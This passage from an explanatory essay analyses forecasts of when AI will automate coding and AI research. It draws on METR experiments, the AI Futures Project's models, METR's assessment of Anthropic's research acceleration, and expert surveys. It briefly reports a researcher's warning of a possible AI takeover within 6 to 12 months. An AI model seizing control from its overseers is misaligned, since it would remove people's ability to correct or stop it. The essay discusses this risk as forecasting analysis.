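The finding was also soon out of date. In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less time. Both intervals included no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they did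 not want to do without it.

In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and estimated that it made their work twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. These figures measure the value of work rather than its speed, but they are still self-reports of the kind the trial had shown to be unreliable. Lifland was right to take the trial seriously in July 2025, but it measured early 2025 tools and could not show how fast the benefit would grow.

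### How the December model dates the automated coder

The AI Futures Model, like the simpler of the April simulations, starts from METR's time horizons. A forecaster could extend the trend in those horizons over time until it reaches the level an automated coder would need, if AI companies kept adding computing power and researchers at the same rate. The AI Futures Project saw a significant chance that they would not, given limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy.

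The model therefore extends the trend against *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better software:

*E* = *C* × *S*

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the leading AI, and *S* is how efficiently its software uses that power compared with today's software. A company that trains an AI with four times the computing power and software three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. The forecasters work out how much effective compute corresponded to each past time horizon and extrapolate to the horizon an automated coder needs. They then calculate when a company will have that much effective compute.

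Lifland set the required horizon at more than a century of skilled human work. Kokotajlo thought that was far too long and used a lower figure. In both versions, each doubling of the horizon needs less additional effective compute than the one before, for the reasons the project had given in its reply to titotal.

To project software efficiency, the model uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

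*S*′/*S* = *R* / *S*ᵝ

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency. *R* is the amount of effective research, which depends on coding, computing power for experiments and research taste. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. As software gets better, *S*ᵝ grows, so a company needs more research to keep the same rate of progress.

AI affects the equation through *R*. In the model, AI does a growing share of coding tasks, starting from an estimate of how much it helps programmers today and reaching 100% at the automated coder milestone. More coding labor lets the company run experiments sooner, which improves the software and raises effective compute. AI can then take over more of the coding.

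If a collapse in spending would end a technological trend, a slowdown in spending should at least slow it. Some readers nevertheless thought the forecasters should have kept projecting progress by calendar time, because trends in technology often stay steady for decades even though spending varies, as Moore's law did for computer chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argued that if computing power grows half as fast, time horizons will also grow half as fast, because software progress depends on computing power too. Using a projection of OpenAI's computing power, it estimated that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. The AI Futures Model predicts a shorter delay, partly because in that model AI takes over some of the research.

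### Where the extra years came from

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The April time-horizon simulation had given January 2027 if the doublings sped up and September 2028 if they stayed steady, so the estimate moved later by about five years or a little over three, respectively. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference because the doublings also speed up in the new median run.

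| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for the time-horizon trend and other parameters | 1 year |
| The leading company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labor | 1 year |

Roughly half of the largest item comes from the term *S*ᵝ in the equation above, which the original April simulation mistakenly left out. Suppose that growing staff and computing power would double software efficiency every year, and that AI then permanently doubles the amount of research. In the April simulation, efficiency would double twice a year from then on, or 20 times in a decade. With the term included, and β set to 1 for simplicity, it would double only about 11 times, because the extra research soon uses up the easier improvements. AI would put the company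 about one doubling ahead without permanently raising its pace. A smaller β gives a larger lead, but still a limited one.

The forecasters had also overestimated the speedup AI would provide before it could do all the coding. About half of the difference in this speedup between the two models comes from the coding error that titotal exposed, and the rest from a more pessimistic view of partial automation.

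That pessimism is reasonable because when AI can do half of the coding tasks, people can move to the other half, but the project still has to wait for them to finish. The table assumes that AI's work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another, as in METR's simpler forecasting model. It also uses the AI Futures Model's rule that coding speed grows with roughly the square root of the available labor, because larger teams are harder to coordinate.

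| Share of coding tasks AI can do | Human labor for each remaining task | Coding speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as much | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 10 times as much | 3.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times as much | 10 times |

Most of the speedup comes at the very end. In the AI Futures Model, AI can make up slightly for missing work, so the figures differ, but the pattern is similar. Research speeds up even less than coding because computing power limits the number of experiments, which the April simulation also left out.

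Very little of the five-year shift came directly from events. About 0.6 years, roughly an eighth of the total, came from METR's 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's April parameters implied. That figure may be too high because it ignores the strong result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon. The lower projections for computing power and staff may reflect some news, but they are mainly judgments about the future.

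The comparison also overstates the change in December because it starts from the simulation as first published. Corrections made in May and after titotal's critique had already moved that simulation's median by more than two years. Lifland had taken the May corrections into account in July.

### What the forecasters did with the result

As in April, Lifland adjusted the model's output, moving his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. He expected fewer simple mistakes this time because the team had tested the new model much more thoroughly. In the model, training data improves in step with algorithms, but he worried that data might become a bottleneck, especially if AI-generated data proved unreliable.

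Kokotajlo, by contrast, felt that the model's date was too late. Given how far AI had come in the previous five years, he had a strong sense that the automated coder was at most five years away, and he had written *What 2026 Looks Like* almost entirely from intuition. He nevertheless concluded that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model, keeping its median of late 2029. He did not trust the model very much, but he trusted no other single method more.

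His other calculations gave him little reason to overrule it. If every doubling of the time horizon took the same amount of time and nothing else changed, the automated coder arrived in 2034. If each doubling took about four months, as recent ones had, the automated coder arrived in 2030. AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and multiplying by 4.1 annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

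Like Greenblatt, Kokotajlo saw fast progress in the data but doubted it would continue. He thought scaling up reinforcement learning had given companies a temporary boost, because they could not keep expanding it as fast once it used most of their training compute. In December he thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two.

### What a change of model can tell us

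Lifland's November revision came largely from a new forecasting model that included several factors missing from the old one, so it was not a sign that AI had stalled. When a forecaster moves a date because of a new model, the change is weak evidence of whether AI is progressing faster or slower than expected.

The same mistakes partly explain why the estimates were at their earliest when *AI 2027* appeared. The simulations' early dates had led Lifland to move his AGI median to an earlier date in April.

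The revision also shows how poorly a simulation captures uncertainty about its own design. The April time-horizon simulation gave a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by August 2027, while the new model gave 9%. The same small group produced both figures within nine months, from mostly the same data. Each simulation varies its parameters widely but keeps its equations fixed, and in this case changing the equations moved the estimate by several years. Lifland's habit of adjusting the result by hand is crude, but it at least allows for this uncertainty.

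The next correction could move the date earlier or later. All four changes in the breakdown moved it later, which suggests that the April simulation had left out mostly obstacles. But the December model leaves out some things that would speed AI up, such as automated chip research, and it could contain mistakes in either direction.

In February 2026, METR published a much simpler model that gave a similar date, predicting 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. It does not use time horizons, the hardest quantity to interpret, so it is somewhat reassuring that the December result does not depend on them. The model offers only partial support because it uses the same equation for diminishing returns and predicts a different milestone.

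Better evidence could settle part of the dispute. The largest item in the breakdown depends on how much AI helps with coding before it can do all the coding itself, which researchers can in principle measure. Kokotajlo said in December that he would rather extrapolate this coding uplift than time horizons if someone had run a good study of it every six months. METR's trials were the closest thing available, but they required programmers to do some tasks without AI, which programmers were increasingly unwilling to do.

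## What moved the estimates earlier in 2026?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates earlier three times in 2026. The April revision came because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. In August they added two new ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, which changed their forecasts only a little. The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping.

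| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's | Halstead's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Before 2028 | Before 2028 | Before 2028 |

The April post put Lifland's earlier median in early 2032, a few months before the date in his December forecast. The last row is an inference. In November all three thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and by the project's definition such an AI is also an automated coder. Lifland's estimate therefore shifted by at least two years in less than three months.

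### April: faster doublings and a lower bar

In December, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened this to 4 months in Kokotajlo's estimate and 4.5 in Lifland's. One reason was that METR had revised its test, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. On the new version, according to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons were growing about tenfold a year (equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

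Part of the revision therefore came from better measurement of past progress. But three newly tested models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) also continued the fast trend that began in 2024.

Kokotajlo made a second change. He had required an 80% time horizon of three years for the automated coder, and he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Suppose AI can now do two-hour tasks at that reliability and every doubling takes the same time. The waiting times in months would be:

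| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 64 | 46 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 55 | 40 |

The faster doublings move the estimate earlier by well over a year, and the lower required horizon moves it by another six to nine months. Both effects are smaller in the AI Futures Model, where later doublings come more quickly. The doubling time is based on measurements, but the required horizon has always been a guess, and one impressive model is weak evidence for dividing it by three.

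The forecasters also pointed to the popularity of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. They gave a little weight, too, to the fact that some researchers they respected at AI companies still expected automated AI research even sooner than they did. If nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, they reasoned, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

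Schwarz also changed his estimate for the superhuman coder that month, from 2032 to 2031. The 2032 figure matches the median from FutureSearch's simulation rather than its final median of 2033. In his update for FutureSearch, he was struck by how closely events resembled *AI 2027*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, Anthropic had restricted it to about 40 organizations, and the Pentagon had threatened to use emergency powers to make the company remove its safety guardrails. He still thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with the government were real, but was less sure they would delay progress much.

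A model that good at hacking is evidence about coding ability, but the quarrel with the Pentagon is not. If anything, the quarrel shows the government friction that FutureSearch had expected to slow companies down.

### August: dating the automated coder by coding uplift

By August the forecasters had come to prefer *coding uplift* to the time horizon as a measure. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the benefit from AI is the uplift minus one. The simplest version of the method assumes that this benefit keeps doubling at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

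In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months. The benefit has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

Kokotajlo had little solid evidence for the first number. His lower bound was 1.04, from METR's second experiment with programmers. At the high end, an April survey of Anthropic staff averaged 4. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research as a whole, where the uplift is presumably lower than for coding alone.

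The doubling time came from the same staff surveys. The reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the benefit (the uplift minus 1) had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the growth was slower.

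Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. But exaggerating by a constant factor doesn't change the doubling time, so Kokotajlo could use the surveys to estimate the growth rate without trusting the size of the benefit they reported. This doesn't work if the exaggeration grew during those seven months, which may well have happened as enthusiasm for coding agents spread.

The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

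| Changed input | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Benefit doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Milestone requires an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The last row uses the uplift that the full AI Futures Model calculates for the milestone, which adds only four months. That small difference is the method's main advantage. Under the old method, Kokotajlo required a horizon of one year and Lifland more than a century, a difference of almost seven doublings. With uplift, the threshold for the milestone is much clearer, and the main uncertainty is about the present, which could in principle be measured.

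The full model gives earlier dates than this calculation because the doublings speed up as AI takes over more of the coding. That is largely why Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027 rather than May 2028.

### Revenue as a third method

The forecasters also extrapolated from the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer. They related it to the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. So far revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index rose by about that much each year. They guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder, and calculated when the index would reach the corresponding level.

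Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected this to slow and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. Industry totals are hard to extrapolate because their growth can accelerate even if no company grows faster than before, as the faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026. Much of that acceleration came from the rising share of Anthropic, which was growing faster than the rest.

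Each forecaster chose weights for uplift, revenue and time horizons, and the model used those weights to combine the three distributions. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight. Revenue measures coding ability only indirectly, since it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells to customers instead of using for research.

All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods rely on the same projections of computing power and research progress. The forecasters also acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward inputs that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs.

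Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he thought that was too confident and lowered it to 60%. He had also seen early results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts at research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. If so, AI was closer to doing research on its own than the coding measures alone suggested.

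### November: METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For it, a small team spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

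METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The published evidence for the doubling comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because the data understate how good Anthropic's older models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

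Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. He also noted that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. The Associated Press story in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), did not mention that limit in its opening, which described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

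### From "twice as fast" to 1.7

Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Two simple calculations give the same number. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or 1.74. If it is instead responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9 in the benchmark estimate, it adds 0.72, which makes the pace 1.72 times the old one.

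The result depends on both of METR's numbers. The table uses the logarithmic calculation.

| Overall pace compared with before | AI-driven speedup if AI accounts for 80% | If AI accounts for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 times | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 times | 2.41 | 1.73 |

Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If the true pace was near the bottom of METR's range, he was about right and there was little to explain. If it was at METR's central estimate, the AI Futures Project's model was badly wrong. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 times or more by November was less than 4%.

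### How the forecasters arrived at 2027

Until then, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On November 10 he, Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors all forecast that one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their chances of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They wrote the post quickly because they thought it urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors. These were the dates their methods gave:

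| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in employees' self-reported speedups | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if a software intelligence explosion occurs | During 2027 |
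| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

In the straight-line calculation, AI reaches that point by the end of 2027 even if Anthropic only keeps up its recent pace, without accelerating further. The calculation gives July or September, depending on whether it includes uncertainty about the inputs. This is the most useful result in the post for anyone who doubts that AI will keep speeding up research, although it still assumes that the pace METR measured was real and will last.

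The final method keeps the old model but discards every simulation that doesn't match METR's findings. In the remaining simulations, AI typically matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026, so it needed little further improvement. When the forecasters also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, which they thought fit the evidence, the dates moved later.

Filtering is a legitimate way to update a model, but here it relies on a small, extreme part of the distribution. When an observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, either an unlikely version of the model is correct or the model is wrong. Filtering assumes that an unlikely version is correct. The forecasters also looked for mistakes in the model's assumptions, but reached no strong conclusion. February 2027 deserves less trust than the dates from the simpler methods. The forecasters seem to have recognized this,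 since they forecast 2027 in general rather than a specific month.

Several of the methods also use Anthropic's internal data or its employees' opinions, so one systematic error at Anthropic could make all of their estimates too early.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains step by step why doubling overall progress requires AI to help researchers by far more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

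Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If software normally contributes between half and two-thirds of progress, and AI speeds up only the software, then software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

Software research in turn needs both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed the two matter equally, so if computing power is fixed, the speed of research grows with the square root of labor. Making research 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Because of diminishing returns, maintaining that pace after several months takes still more. She ended up with a labor speedup of about 10, as if every researcher had ten days to work for each calendar day.

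That is close to what Anthropic's employees reported in informal emoji polls on Slack, where the speedup had reached 12 by October. Cotra found the match striking but thought a speedup well above or below 10 was plausible.

Tadepalli also relied on the polls at first, but then changed his mind. Using a model by Greenblatt, he had calculated that a sevenfold labor speedup would be enough to make overall progress 1.6 times as fast. He later worked out that such a speedup would also mean Anthropic should prefer to fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, rather than give up its best AI. He doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

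OpenAI had asked its own researchers a question of this kind, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, these answers imply a labor speedup of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. AI would then account for about 15% of a doubling rather than 80%.

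The OpenAI survey's question is better because people find it easier to imagine losing colleagues than to estimate how many times more productive AI makes them. But it compares the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so it leaves out whatever that model contributed. The survey also covers a different company. Tadepalli expected the real figure to be slightly higher than 1.3.

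Other evidence falls in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated their gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from that figure that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

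METR had reason to treat the polls as very loose evidence. In its survey that spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In April, Greenblatt had written in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he thought a true fourfold labor speedup very unlikely, and that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe in one.

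### More experiments, or a single jump

Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR had ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not compute for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much compute for experiments as its past trend would suggest, Greenblatt's model implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast even without any help from AI. Tadepalli considers such an increase extremely likely. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they suddenly get more done.

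An increase of that size would explain about 31% of a doubling. Tadepalli expects computing power to explain half. If the same relationship holds, that would require computing power for experiments to be about three times its trend level, which is possible, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it was. The cause matters for forecasts because a company can't keep increasing its computing power faster than the trend for long, whereas help from AI may keep growing.

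His two estimates are too small to explain METR's result. Multiplying 1.24 for extra experiments by 1.11 for AI gives 1.38 times the earlier pace, which is well short of 2 but almost exactly what METR found when it included every developer's models. So the skeptical account can be right only if Anthropic's progress really sped up by about 1.4 times, or if something else has made progress easier.

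In *Updates from METR report*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, Davidson (2026) argued that anyone who accepts the faster pace but doubts AI's role in it should conclude that research effort now brings more progress than before. For instance, reinforcement learning may have been a very productive discovery. Either way, he thought the automation of AI research was closer. His argument doesn't cover a temporary surge in computing power for experiments, because the company would then only have put in more effort. He also thought the result refuted the strongest claims that computing power limits research, though the limit could still start to bind later. He changed his view more moderately on whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

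The benchmark data may also reflect a large one-time jump with Mythos. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fit quite well. METR's data are evidence against a jump alone, because unreleased models kept improving at the faster pace. But if part of the year's gain was a jump, the continuing rate is less than 1.9 times the earlier one, and extending the full 1.9 through 2027 would count the jump twice.

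Tadepalli also pointed to Google DeepMind. Many people, including him, had thought it was falling behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with their research. Then its Gemini 4 models caught up on public benchmarks, although its own results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. Catching up should have been hard if AI help were already decisive. Anthropic could still be further ahead with unreleased models, so this casts more doubt on a runaway lead than on the measured speedup.

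### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it described that material as far as it could.

Outsiders can examine the benchmark scores behind METR's doubling, and several have replotted them. But according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so the 80% is a guess that outsiders can't check, and the 1.7 depends on it. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the full case was stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine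 it.

Anthropic's public statements are in line with METR's conclusion. Six weeks before the report, in documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. It then said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra thought it had already met that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

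### How others changed their forecasts

Mowshowitz (2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*) thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction but too far. He gave somewhat under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though he would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also wondered why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. By his account, the November shift was partly a response to news, but much of it was a late correction.

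The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave three days of talks that month and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. He was warning about what could happen rather than giving a median date. Mowshowitz reported that Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, which is later than the AI Futures Project's new dates suggest.

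Tadepalli moved in the opposite direction. Soon after METR's report, he published an explanation that largely supported its findings. But on November 22, after more thought and the OpenAI survey, he wrote that people were updating too quickly and that he did not expect superintelligence in 2027.

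## How do these medians compare with surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms?

Most larger groups have given later dates for AGI than Kokotajlo and Lifland, in some cases decades later. The exception is the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose median fell between theirs at the start of 2026. The table also includes superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting near-term events, mostly in politics and economics.

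| Who answered | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus users | December 2024 | An AI passes a four-part test | 50% by 2031 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | The same | 50% by 2033 |
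| Panel of AI experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 50% by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047, on the same condition |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | AGI | 50% by December 2030 |
| Lifland | January 2026 | AGI | 50% by January 2035 |

The researchers' answers are the oldest in the table, and their dates were already moving earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The headline of the 2024 round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends with "sooner than we thought". Similar researchers would therefore probably give a date earlier than 2047 now.

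### How the wording changes the answer

Both of the researchers' dates come from one survey. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal took part, and 1,714 of them answered a question about human-level AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) called it the largest survey of its kind.

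The survey had two questions about full automation. One was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was when it would be possible to build machines that could do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

The second date was 69 years after the first, which makes little sense. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, or may not have thought carefully. The wording counts against the first explanation, because the question was about what machines could do, not whom anyone would employ.

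The answers about AI research have the same problem. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Yet when AI Impacts asked about AI doing every task, including AI research, the median answers were higher, at 10% within ten years and 30% within twenty. People seem to give lower probabilities when they picture a particular job. The lower figures make the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues now expect in 2027 unlikely even by 2043.

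Half of the survey's respondents named the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within a stated number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the median answers before any processing.

| Event | Asked for a year | Asked for a chance |
|---|---|---|
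| Every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Respondents asked to name a year put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task at 2043, while those asked to name the chance by a given year reached 50% only in 2063. AI Impacts assigned the two forms of the question at random, so both groups should have had similar knowledge of AI and similar views. The 20-year difference therefore comes from the form of the question. It is about as large as the widest recorded gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates, which was 21 years in July 2022.

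### How thousands of answers become one date

The published date of 2047 is a product of the analysis. Each respondent supplied three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, which gave a probability *F* for every year *t*. They then averaged the curves of all *n* respondents:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

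The average probability reaches 50% in 2047, but it depends heavily on people with strong opinions. Suppose five researchers give chances of 1%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 90% for the same year. Their average is 37% and their median is 10%, but neither number shows that the researchers are split into two groups.

A few respondents wrote enormous numbers, which makes the mean useless as a summary. The mean answer for a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

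Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the average, and combined the questions about tasks and occupations. His curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He also replaced the original curves, which could not pass through all three of a respondent's points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the original curve showed 99.98%. Replacing the curves hardly changed the overall result.

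I would not replace 2047 with 2073. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the middle probability was a better choice than the average, and only moderate confidence in combining the two questions. But both dates come from the same answers, which is a good reason to follow his advice and show the disagreement rather than reduce the survey to a single year. For 2048, a quarter of the researchers gave full automation less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. He also found that the earlier date, for tasks, had been reported far more widely than the later one, for occupations.

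A median from Lifland or Kokotajlo summarizes one person's uncertainty, which he estimated with a simulation and then adjusted by judgment. An averaged survey curve instead mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that each accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts in the expert panel described below. The averaged curve can therefore be much wider than a typical member's forecast.

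The small team also has to make its assumptions consistent. In its model, AI can't automate every cognitive task before it automates AI research, but survey respondents could give answers that implied this. The model is also public, which let titotal find the error in its code, whereas nobody can check the reasoning behind thousands of answers to a survey that takes about 15 minutes.

One careless respondent barely changes the survey's result, whereas that one error in the code moved Lifland's simulated median by months. But having many respondents doesn't protect a survey from mistakes they all make, and the wording of the questions moved this survey's result by decades.

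### An expert panel with a similar definition

A better comparison is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that panelists made between April 20 and May 11, 2026. They estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, an AI system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical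 tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

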